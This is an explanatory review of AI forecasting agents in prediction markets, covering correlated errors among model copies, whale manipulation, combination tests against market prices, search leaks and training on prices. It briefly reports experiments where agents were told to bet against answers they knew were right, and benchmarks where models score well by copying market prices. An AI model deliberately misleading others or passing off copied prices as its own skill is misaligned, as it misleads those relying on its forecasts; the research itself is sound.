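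A price near 0.50 does less damage than a wrong price near 0 or 1, because nobody will bet heavily on it or quote it as news. It may even have been sensible, since agent C can solve the puzzle only if it trusts that agent B would have noticed a chance to move the price. If B might have missed it, B's inaction is weak evidence, and C should stay closer to 0.50. C has little reason to trust agents that overpay by £65. When Galanis asked the models about the hat puzzle in a separate session, they described it fairly accurately, but none appeared to recognise it in the market.

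### Ten copies of one model

Begin and colleagues had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, trade on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the agents had no separate pieces of evidence to combine. They started with $100 each, traded for three rounds per question and carried their winnings forward, so agents that had been right gained more influence.

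The ten copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes the group equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents scored between 66.0 and 69.6 per cent, with no sign that larger markets did better.

Copies of a model can be wrong together even if each one answers separately, because some questions are harder for the model than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as the number of copies grows, the majority settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time on the easy 70 per cent of questions, and only 10 per cent of the time on the hard 30 per cent. One copy is right on 69.5 per cent of questions,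 and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.72. A majority of a thousand copies gets all the easy questions right and all the hard ones wrong, so it scores 70 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they are close to what Begin and colleagues measured.

Some of the correlation might have come from traders copying the price, which they could see. Begin and colleagues also ran each agent alone. The errors of Llama copies still had a correlation of 0.59, and the average for copies across four model families was 0.68. Most of the shared error therefore arose without agents following one another.

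### Before and after preference training

Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that usually follows pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred, and adjust the model to make the preferred answer more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. The experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO).

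Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Comparing the checkpoints before and after DPO shows what that stage changed:

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
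| Princeton model, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model was barely better than guessing before DPO, and guesses do not correlate, so the Tulu models are better evidence. The increase appears in all three, so it is plausible that DPO causes it.

It is less clear that the effect harms a market, because accuracy rose in every case, and by ten points in the largest model. An operator would probably prefer ten copies of the 70-billion-parameter model after DPO to ten copies from before it, even though the copies trained with DPO agree more.

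The correlation also depends partly on how decisive a model is. If a model picks at random when it is uncertain, its copies will disagree and look independent. Training it to give the same answer every time raises the correlation, even if its knowledge stays the same. The effect of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, supports this. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation among copies of Llama from 0.85 to 0.54 and hardly changed accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9 per cent. Extra randomness scatters answers around the model's favourite without changing the favourite, so a large crowd still chooses it.

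Researchers disagree about when models lose variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes this loss to the penalty for drifting, which favours majority preferences, and proposes a version of preference training that lets developers control variety separately. But Karouzos and colleagues, as summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), found that some model families lose the most variety earlier, during fine-tuning on example answers. Both papers are about the variety of models' outputs, not shared errors on quiz questions, but they give reason to doubt that DPO is the main cause in every model.

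### Varying roles, temperatures and models

Begin and colleagues then tried to make ten copies of Llama less alike. In one market they gave each agent its own role, such as sceptic, Bayesian or subject expert. In another they gave the agents different temperatures, from 0.2 to 1.8.

| Ten copies of Llama | Error correlation | Effective number of forecasters | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.60 | 1.57 | 70.4% |
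| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 1.99 | 66.0% |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 | 73.2% |

Roles gave the highest accuracy, but each accuracy figure has a margin of error of three to six points, so the gain could be due to chance. A role may lead the model to use knowledge it would otherwise overlook, but it cannot supply facts the model never learned.

Using different models reduced the correlation the most. Among similarly sized Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models, the average correlation between different families was 0.40, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, and adding more agents could raise that to at most 2.5. Begin and colleagues suggest that the remaining correlation comes from knowledge that all such models share.

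### Larger models and other tasks

These markets are a narrow test. Most of the agents ran on models with about 8 billion parameters, and no model had more than 70 billion. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong, so models trained on human writing are especially likely to share those mistakes. The questions also have known answers and require no forecasting. The agents saw the price before stating their confidence, but they were almost always 90 to 100 per cent confident. A fixed rule then set the size of their bets, so they did not plan trades for profit or allow for how other agents behaved.

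Large models may not trade like small ones. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) simulated trading on private information. The small model Qwen3-8B followed a rule that didn't depend on how easily orders moved the price, while GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive benchmark.

Shared errors persist in larger models, however. Kim and colleagues surveyed more than 350 models in 2025 and found that more capable models made more correlated errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Predictions of committee performance were considerably more accurate when they allowed for shared errors. In their mathematical model, shared errors also set a minimum error rate for majority voting that adding members cannot reduce.

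The same thing happens on tasks other than a quiz about misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

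*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama decide how prediction markets had resolved. Each was right about 82 per cent of the time. Their majority vote was less accurate than the roughly 91 per cent expected from three independent judges with that accuracy, and their errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. The paper attributes the shared mistakes mainly to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading search results, so mixing models may help less if they all read the same documents. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that different models also shared a tendency to be too optimistic in live trading calls.

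Agreement can also make prices more accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the price tracked the asset's true value more closely as language-model traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. All the language-model traders in each market used models from one family, but they had accurate information about the asset. Random traders are an easy standard to beat, though, and the result doesn't extend to agents that share a misconception.

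### A rich trader among followers

Begin and colleagues also told some agents to work out the right answer and then bet against it. With nine such agents and one honest one, the market still chose the right answer 59.6 per cent of the time. Similar groups that debated the questions instead were right 44.0 per cent of the time, although debate did better than the market when most agents were honest. An agent can mislead a debate with just a persuasive argument, but it has to risk money to move a market price. This protects the market less against a trader with a lot of money.

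Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied such a trader, known as a whale. One example is the French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket in 2024 and temporarily pushed up his odds. Their simulation contains no language models. A hundred bettors follow simple equations, and at every step each one receives a noisy but unbiased reading of the true value, updates its estimate and places a bet. The whale never changes its mind. In the long run, the price is wrong by

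$$\delta = \rho\Delta$$

where ρ is the whale's share of all the money in the market and Δ is the error in its belief. A whale that holds 30 per cent of the money and is ten points too high therefore keeps the price three points too high. In the simulations, a whale needed about 40 per cent of the money to cause a meaningful error.

Smart and colleagues then let the bettors herd. Each bettor's estimate became a weighted average of its own view and the current price, with weight h on the price. If bettors otherwise respond fully to the latest evidence, putting this rule into the same calculation gives

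$$\delta = \frac{\rho\Delta}{\rho + (1-\rho)(1-h)}$$

With the same whale, the error grows from 3.0 points without herding to 4.6 points at h = 0.5 and 8.1 points at h = 0.9. Bettors who lean towards the price see a smaller gap between it and their own estimates, so they bet less against the whale. The leaning would cancel out if everyone leaned to the same degree, but the whale ignores the price.

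Smart and colleagues found that herding had less effect on how long the error lasted. Weak or moderate herding barely slowed the market's recovery after a shock, but very strong herding slowed it and could make the price swing back and forth. Bettors who were slow to update their estimates also prolonged the error.

The simulation probably makes recovery look too easy, because every bettor receives fresh evidence at every step. In a real market, new evidence about a minor question may not turn up for weeks. In a field experiment that Galanis cites, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly moved the prices of 817 prediction markets and found that the effect was still there after 60 days.

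The value of h for language-model traders is unknown and probably varies with the task. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes one experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings when these appeared in the prompt. In another, optimism spread through a simulated market of up to 1,000 investor agents until it contributed to bubbles. The Federal Reserve's agents, by contrast, relied mostly on their own signals.

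### Unread prices and shared mistakes

Galanis's agents and Begin and colleagues' agents both produced bad prices, but the problems need different remedies. Suppose three agents trade on whether a regulator will approve a merger by June. One has read the court filings, one knows that the regulator cannot vote until July, and one knows what the companies' lawyers expect. If the price stays at 0.50, it does not reflect evidence the traders already have. An operator could give all the agents' notes to a single model, which would conclude that approval by June is impossible. Agents that were better at inferring one another's evidence from trades could reach the same answer without the operator.

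If ten copies of one model all overlooked the voting problem and the price were 0.90, better reasoning about one another's trades would not reveal the problem, because it is missing from all their notes. Only a trader with another source could correct the price.

Prices are also harder to interpret when traders share models, because the price does not show which model placed each order. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider requiring traders to disclose which models they use. A trader who knew that all ten buyers used the same model could treat their purchases as roughly one opinion. That would keep the price from becoming too extreme, but someone would still have to find out that the regulator cannot vote.

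## Tests of whether AI forecasts add anything to the market price

If an AI forecaster discovered that the regulator cannot vote and traded on it, the market price would become more accurate. To look for such improvements on real questions, researchers compare AI forecasts with market prices once the outcomes are known. This comparison is easy to get wrong because an AI can score well by copying the market price.

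### How far repeating the price gets a forecaster

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, use "piggybacking" to describe a model copying human forecasts. Many test questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people may have bet on them for years. For example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and had posted their reasoning. If a model may have seen those odds, scoring as well as the human crowd doesn't show whether it forecast the event or copied the crowd.

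The best-known test of AI forecasting is *ForecastBench* (2024), a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events. At its launch, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions. Some of the questions come from markets such as Polymarket and Manifold, and others are about published figures, such as whether a share price will rise. On unresolved market questions, the organisers scored forecasts against the crowd's forecast. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a system that looked up the price would get a perfect score on these questions.

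Even on questions with known outcomes, the price is hard to beat. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared four AI systems with a baseline that simply submitted the crowd's value on every market question. All four systems had that value in their prompts and could also search the web. Murphy reports scores on the Brier Index, which converts the mean Brier score to a scale where higher is better:

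$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\,\big(1 - \sqrt{\text{mean Brier score}}\big)$$

A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. On 200 market questions from October and November 2025, the crowd's forecast scored 81.5, equivalent to a mean Brier score of 0.034. Two of the AI systems entered only one of the two months, so the last column shows the crowd's score on the questions each system answered.

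| System | Brier Index, market questions | Crowd's value on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy's system | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 81.5 |
| Foresight-32B | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

Two of the four systems would have done better by copying the crowd forecast in their prompts. Murphy's system ranked first, but its lead over the crowd could easily be luck. It was 0.1 points behind the crowd on the October questions and 5.1 points ahead on the November ones.

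The public leaderboard showed the same thing in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro tied for third place with Grok 4.20, a tenth of a point behind Cassi, the best AI entry. Gemini answered each question once, with the crowd's value in its prompt and no web search.

The leaderboard adjusts for the difficulty of each market question by subtracting the price's Brier score and adding a constant. A forecaster that always repeats the price therefore gets the same adjusted score on every question, and anyone can check which entrants do better. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, made this comparison for the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given. None beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though a May 2026 entry by Cassi came close, as did the median of the superforecasters, people with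 a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would appear to beat the price at the usual 5 per cent threshold even if all were exactly as good as it.

If superforecasters have no proven edge over the market price, an AI can match them without adding anything to the price. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions.

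*Not So Fast* (2026), from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the Forecasting Research Institute still had not dealt with models copying market prices. The best model in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. If prices have a standard deviation of 0.30, a correlation that high means the forecasts typically differed from the price by only about three percentage points.

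Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. According to the system's explanation of its forecast for the April 2026 meeting, it had relied heavily on market information.

### The combination test

An AI forecast can be less accurate than the price and still improve it. To find out, researchers mix the two. If m is the price and a the AI forecast, the mixture is

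$$c = (1-w)\,m + w\,a$$

They then look for the weight w between 0 and 1 that gives the mixture the best Brier score. This amounts to regressing the outcomes on the two forecasts with weights that must sum to one. If the best w is above zero and the mixture scores better than the price alone, the AI has added information. The formula for the best weight shows what the test measures. With y as the outcome, 1 or 0,

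$$w^* = \frac{\text{mean of } (y-m)(a-m)}{\text{mean of } (a-m)^2}$$

The numerator is positive when the AI tends to be above the price on questions where the price is too low, and below it where the price is too high. An AI that repeats the price has a − m = 0 on every question and gets no credit, so the test accounts for copying without anyone having to find out whether the AI saw the price.

Suppose the market prices each of a hundred mergers at 0.60, and 60 of them go through. An AI forecasts 0.70 for half of them and 0.50 for the rest. If 65 per cent of the first half and 55 per cent of the second half go through, the AI and the price have the same Brier score, 0.240. But the best mixture, which weights them equally, forecasts 0.65 and 0.55 and improves the score to 0.2375. If instead 60 per cent of each half go through, the AI's disagreements with the price are noise, its score is 0.250,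 and its best weight is zero.

The weight can also be written in terms of the two scores. Let D be the mean squared disagreement, the bottom line of the fraction above. Then

$$w^* = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\text{AI's score} - \text{price's score}}{2D}$$

An AI therefore gets a positive weight whenever its Brier score is worse than the price's by less than D. If the AI has the same score as the price but gives different forecasts, its weight is one half, and the average of its forecasts and the price always scores better than either one on those questions.

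Luck can still produce a positive weight. The gain in the merger example is only 0.0025, and distinguishing it from chance would take about 1,500 independent questions. Fitting the weight and measuring the gain on the same questions also overstates the gain, because w = 0 reproduces the price and so the best mixture can never score worse than the price. A common remedy is to fit the weight on all but one question, score the mixture on the one left out, and repeat for each question.

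### Bridgewater's forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the hedge fund Bridgewater, applies this test in the most detail. Its system sends ten agents to research a question separately. A supervising agent looks for points where they disagree and runs more searches to settle them. A final formula moves the probability away from 0.5, because language models tend to hedge.

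The researchers first compared five ways of forecasting 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets. The system could not open the sites of the largest prediction markets, so it received the market price only when the prompt included it.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model, no search, no price | 0.116 |
| Language model, no search, with price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
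| Language model with search, no price | 0.085 |
| Language model with search and price | 0.075 |

Seeing the price helped the model that could not search, but it would have done better still by submitting the price unchanged. The best overall system in the original ForecastBench study had the same problem. It scored 0.109 on these questions, worse than the 0.096 scored by the price it was given. When the first model could search, it beat the price without seeing it, and seeing the price improved its forecasts further. This suggests that the research and the price each contained information the other lacked, though 76 questions are too few to measure how much.

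Alur and colleagues also ran the combination test on these questions. The best weight on the AI forecast was 0.87, but the mixture scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone at 0.075. They concluded that the price added nothing to their forecasts. But 0.075 is also the score of the version that had the price in its prompt. If the test used that version, the AI forecast already reflected the price, so mixing the price in again could add little.

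Their larger test used busier markets, each with at least 5,000 contracts traded. It covered 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that closed between 2 April and 23 May 2025. The researchers forecast each market at five dates, for a total of 1,610 questions.

| Forecast | Brier score | Weight in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.126 | 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) |
| Market price | 0.111 | 0.67 (0.53 to 0.80) |
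| Mixture, each question left out in turn | 0.106 | |

This is the clearest evidence so far that an AI can be less accurate than a well-traded market and still add information that the price lacks. The formula above, with a weight of 0.33 and a gap of 0.015 between the scores, implies that the AI typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points, so it was certainly not copying. The gain was modest, about 4 per cent of the price's score. The interval is probably too narrow if it treats the 1,610 questions as independent, because each group of five shares one outcome.

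### Leaks from the future

All these questions had resolved before the AI forecast them, and the researchers restricted its searches to earlier pages. Such filters let later information through because web pages change after their stated publication date and search engines rank old pages partly by what later became important. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute.

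In a combination test, a leaked outcome looks the same as added information, because the AI knows something that traders at the time did not. For leaks alone to explain the weight of 0.33, the AI would have had to know the outcomes of about 13 per cent of the questions, assuming that its other disagreements with the price were noise and that the price was about as accurate on the leaked questions as on the rest.

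Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65 per cent of their search results contained later information. On ForecastBench questions, replacing every suspicious forecast with 0.50 hardly changed the score. But even a low rate of leaks per result can affect many questions, because agents run many searches on each. In Murphy's audit of a different system, only 1.5 per cent of the results that reached the agent contained later information, yet they affected 14 of the 76 questions it had researched on the web. Most such information does not reveal an outcome. Leaks may therefore account for part of the weight on Bridgewater's forecaster, but probably not all of it.

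Forecasting events that have not happened yet removes the problem. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system every night for a week on open markets. On the 64 that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 and the price scored 0.111 (lower is better). Without search it scored 0.361, worse than always saying 50 per cent. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that 64 markets are too few to show whether the AI or the price was more accurate. For 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open, the researchers could only measure how close the AI came to the price. Search brought it closer, which they read as a sign of skill, but an AI that copied the price would have scored perfectly on that measure.

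### Early and uncertain markets

A market's price may be easier to improve on at some times than at others. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. The models did not see the price. Their skill score is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so a positive score means the model beat the market. The table shows the scores of three models with search.

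| Model | 1% of market's life | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, and none did just before it closed. A new market may have few traders, so an agent with a search engine can find public facts that nobody has traded on yet. By the close, the price reflects months of trading. The late skill scores also look worse than they are, because they are measured relative to the market's error, which is small by then. If the market's Brier score were 0.05, a skill score of −0.83 would mean the model's Brier score was about 0.09.

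The models also did better when the market price was near 0.50. Seven of the ten beat the market when the price was between 0.40 and 0.60, and Claude's skill score in that range was +0.30. All ten did much worse than the market when the price was below 0.10 or above 0.90.

Lee and colleagues did not mix the models' forecasts with the price, but the result can be roughly estimated from their figures. Claude differed from the price by more than 20 points in 303 of its 750 forecasts, so its mean squared disagreement with the price was at least 0.016. Its overall score was 6.8 per cent worse than the market's. That gap is smaller than 0.016 unless the market was hardly better than a constant forecast of 0.50, so by the rule above, Claude would have received a positive weight in a mixture despite its worse score.

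Claude's strong disagreements with the market also contained useful information. When the price was between 0.40 and 0.60 and Claude differed from it by more than 20 points, the outcome went Claude's way 81 per cent of the time. When the price was within ten points of 0 or 1, the outcome did so only 20 per cent of the time. The researchers list these cases as losses, but the market had given Claude's side a chance of less than 10 per cent, so that side won more than twice as often as the price implied. Claude was much too confident, so its own forecasts scored badly, but moving the price a little towards them would have made it more accurate.

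There were only 81 of these cases, and each market appears up to five times, so a few surprising markets could account for the whole effect. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error for any of these results.

### Hiding the price and searching the news

Newer models come closer to the market. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and Deng asked eight models to forecast 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. Their agents searched about 20 million archived news pages captured before that date, and live web pages that a separate model had screened for later information. The researchers also excluded pages from known prediction-market sites. For 54 of the questions, they could compare the agents' forecasts with a Polymarket price taken about a minute before the forecast date.

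Without search, every model did worse than the market price, by 1.8 to 10.8 points on the Brier Index. With search, six of the eight were between 1.8 points behind and 2.7 ahead, and three were slightly ahead. Each model answered each question only once, and 54 questions are too few to show that any of them is better than the market.

The gain from search depended more on how much a model read than on how accurate it was without search. Across the eight models, the number of pages read per question had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the gain. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it opened less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points.

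Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that 15 models without search were substantially less accurate than the play-money market Manifold, even when compared with the market price at each model's training cutoff. News that reached the market after the cutoffs therefore does not explain the models' weakness.

Wang and colleagues suggest that search closes the gap because it lets the agents gather public information that traders had already used. If so, matching the price's accuracy may show only that the agents can reconstruct the price. The paper doesn't report a combination test or how far the agents' forecasts were from the price. That distance matters because, by the rule above, combining the price with an equally accurate forecast would improve it to the extent that the two disagree.

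In one of their failure cases, the agents picked up a consensus from the news rather than from the market price. Published forecasts of a film's opening weekend were all too high. The agents adopted them and treated the few dissenting ones as unlikely extremes. Hiding the market price could not have helped, because the mistake was in the news that everyone read.

### A market that added nothing

The same test can show whether a market adds anything to other forecasts. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) examined 16 weekly Polymarket markets on influenza hospital admissions in the United States between January and May 2026. They mixed the market's probabilities with those of the FluSight ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many research groups for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The best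 mixture gave the market zero weight under both the Brier score and a logarithmic score. A third score, which accounts for how far off a forecast is, favoured a small weight on the market, but the gain was negligible.

The comparison favoured the market. The researchers averaged the market's scores over the whole time it was open, including days after the research groups had submitted their forecasts. They also chose the weight on the same 16 events they used to judge it, which can only make a mixture look better. Even so, 16 events are very few, and a zero weight does not prove that traders knew nothing.

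But some prices were plainly wrong. The contracts were on a cumulative total, which cannot fall, yet traders in the first market put 7.8 per cent of the probability on totals below the one already published. Only $15,000 to $25,000 changed hands in an average week. For measles, which has no expert ensemble, a standard statistical model that used only past case counts beat the market in every month studied.

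Whether an AI agent adds information depends on which consensus it is compared with. An agent that found the FluSight forecast online and submitted it unchanged would have earned nearly all the weight in a mixture with the Polymarket price. It would have added information to the market but none to what epidemiologists already knew. Traders would still have been better off, and the optimists expect cheap AI research to help in this way, by bringing published evidence into neglected markets.

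### When many agents trade on the difference

Every test here compares AI forecasts with recorded prices that those forecasts did not affect. Once agents trade, the price they are compared with already reflects some of their own views. Bridgewater's figures illustrate a possible problem. Suppose one agent moves the price a third of the way towards its own forecast, as the test recommends. The price is then the best possible mixture of the two, with a score of 0.106. A second copy with the same forecast has nothing to add, and moving the price any further would make it worse.

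If the second copy does not know about the first, it moves the price another third of the remaining distance, and so does the third. If other traders do not push back, the scores are as follows:

| Copies that have traded | Weight of the AI forecast in the price | Brier score of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.106 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.125 |

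Three copies are enough to make the price less accurate than if no AI had traded. In a real market, people who still had good evidence could profit by pushing the price back, so the error would probably be smaller and shorter-lived. Trading costs would also stop agents from acting on small differences between their forecasts and the price.

Agents that re-ran the test on current prices would avoid the mistake, but they would have trouble interpreting a weight of zero. It could mean that AI never had anything to add, or that an earlier agent had already moved the price to the best mixture. Alur and colleagues similarly note that widely available AI forecasters may make later forecasting harder in competitive settings such as financial markets. Their weight of one-third comes from markets that closed in spring 2025 and may already be out of date.

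The other two-thirds of the weight went to the market price. A combination test takes that price as given, so it cannot show whether traders would keep doing research if AI agents took some of the profit that pays for it.

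## What training on market prices teaches a forecaster

How far an AI forecaster departs from the market depends partly on how its developer trained it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question several times, a formula scores each answer, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developer chooses whether to score the answers against the outcome or against the market price on the day of the forecast.

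### Learning from a die

Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), uses a die to show how a single outcome can reward a worse forecast. The correct probability of a fair die showing a six is about 17 per cent. If a six comes up, that forecast has a squared error of 0.69, while a forecast of 100 per cent has an error of 0. If any other number comes up, a forecast of 0 per cent scores slightly better than 17 per cent. Over many rolls, 17 per cent has the lower average error, 0.139 against 0.167 for always forecasting 0, but this advantage comes entirely from the roughly one in six rolls that show a six.

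A training algorithm must therefore count that rare, large error at its full size. The standard version of GRPO, the algorithm Levy used, does not. It divides the scores on each question by their spread, so that every question counts about equally. If the model answers 0 and 17 per cent to the die question, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the roll. The answer of 0 gets +1 five times in six, so the model learns to answer 0. Without the division, 0 gets +0.014 on each of those five rolls and −0.153 on the sixth, so the model learns to answer 17 per cent.

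Experiments confirm the effect. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), models trained on random yes-or-no results with standard GRPO became highly overconfident, while two algorithms without this step produced well-calibrated models. *AlphaBet* (2026) argues more generally that the training update can undo a scoring rule's incentive for honest forecasts.

A market price avoids most of this. If traders understand dice, the price is about 0.17 before every roll, and a model that forecasts 17 per cent gets the best score each time.

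### What each target rewards

Let f be the model's forecast, m the price, and π the probability of "yes" given the evidence the model has. Against the price, the squared error (f − m)² is smallest when f = m. Against the outcome, the expected error is (f − π)² + π(1 − π), which is smallest when f = π. If the developer puts weight λ on the price and the rest on the outcome, the expected error is

$$\lambda (f-m)^2 + (1-\lambda)\big[(f-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)\big]$$

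and the best forecast is

$$f^* = \lambda m + (1-\lambda)\pi$$

The three answers are the same under the logarithmic score. With a price of 0.60, evidence that points to 0.75, and equal weights, the best forecast is 0.675, so a model trained on this reward learns to partly copy the price.

The derivation assumes that the model knows the price. If it does not, it scores best against the price by giving its best guess at the price, which is often a good forecast. When prices are right on average and traders already know everything the model knows, that guess equals π, so training on prices teaches the same forecast as training on outcomes, with far less noise.

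The two targets part ways when traders have missed something. Suppose a training set contains many mergers priced at 0.60. In 80 per cent of them the regulator can vote, and three-quarters of those go through. In the rest the regulator has lost its quorum, and none goes through. Overall 60 per cent succeed, so the price is right on average, but traders have overlooked the quorum. A model that can look up the quorum learns to make these forecasts:

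| Training target | Regulator can vote | Regulator cannot vote | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| Half price, half outcome | 0.675 | 0.30 | 0.173 |
| Outcome | 0.75 | 0 | 0.150 |

Training on the price doesn't reward a model for checking the quorum, because the price does not depend on it. The mixed model does check the quorum, and someone who knew the price and λ could work back from its forecast of 0.675 to 0.75. The 0.75 can't be recovered from the price-trained model's forecast of 0.60.

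Training on outcomes takes many more examples, though. When the true chance is 0.60, a single outcome has a variance of 0.24 around it. If prices miss by about ten points at random, their variance is 0.01, so one price is as informative as 24 outcomes. But if prices on this kind of question are also five points too high on average, more prices won't remove that error, and training on outcomes becomes more accurate after about 92 similar questions.

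Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a model of a rocket launch to reach the same conclusion in their position paper, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*. They favour the market price as the training target for events with few precedents, such as presidential elections, and the outcome for events with many.

### Levy's price-trained models

Levy took the 512 yes-or-no questions with the most trading on Polymarket and had a search-based model from the company Perplexity summarise the relevant news in a few paragraphs. Small Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, read each question and its summary and gave 16 forecasts. The reward was the negative cross-entropy against the current price,

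$$m\log f + (1-m)\log(1-f)$$

with a floor of −5. Each model went through the questions once, and the last 128 served as the test. Higher scores, closer to zero, are better. The sizes are in billions of parameters, and the ranges are standard deviations.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.661 ± 0.023 | −0.415 ± 0.120 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.975 ± 0.035 | −0.305 ± 0.007 |
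| Qwen 7B | −0.995 ± 0.148 | −0.406 ± 0.275 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not trained by Levy | −0.62 ± 0.10 | |

The smallest model thus overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, after a few hours of training on one chip. But all three Qwen models started below −0.69, the score a forecaster gets on this measure by answering 50 per cent to every question, whatever the prices are, and Claude was only slightly above it. Much of the gain may have come from no longer making confident mistakes.

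Larger Qwen models did not end up closer to the market price than smaller ones. Levy concludes that the news summaries limited all three, since no model can use news missing from its summary. One summary wrongly implied that a market on the Israel–Iran ceasefire had already resolved "yes", and a trained model answered 100 per cent when the price was 0.6 per cent. Longer summaries helped Claude considerably more than they helped the small models, which also suggests that information was the limit. Two other things could have produced the plateau. Levy ran each size only twice, and the 7B results varied so much that they could hide a moderate effect of size. The maximum possible score is also below zero. If every price were 0.10, a perfect copy of the price would score −0.33.

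All these scores measure agreement with the market, so the experiment cannot show whether a model is ever more accurate than the market. In the merger example, a model that knew about the missing quorum and answered 0 would get the lowest possible score, −5, while a model that repeated the market's 0.60 would get the best. Levy treats the price as the closest available stand-in for the true probability, which is reasonable for heavily traded questions.

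### The case against outcomes, and its weak points

Levy chose to train on market prices after a simulation with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version scored the 1.5B model against the correct answer. A second treated the answer as a percentage chance and scored the model against a random draw of 100 or 0, as if an event had happened or not. A third rewarded only the correct format. After 512 examples, the model solved about 75 per cent of the problems in the first version, 65 per cent in the second and 67.5 per cent in the third, so the noisy targets in the second version had probably taught it nothing useful.

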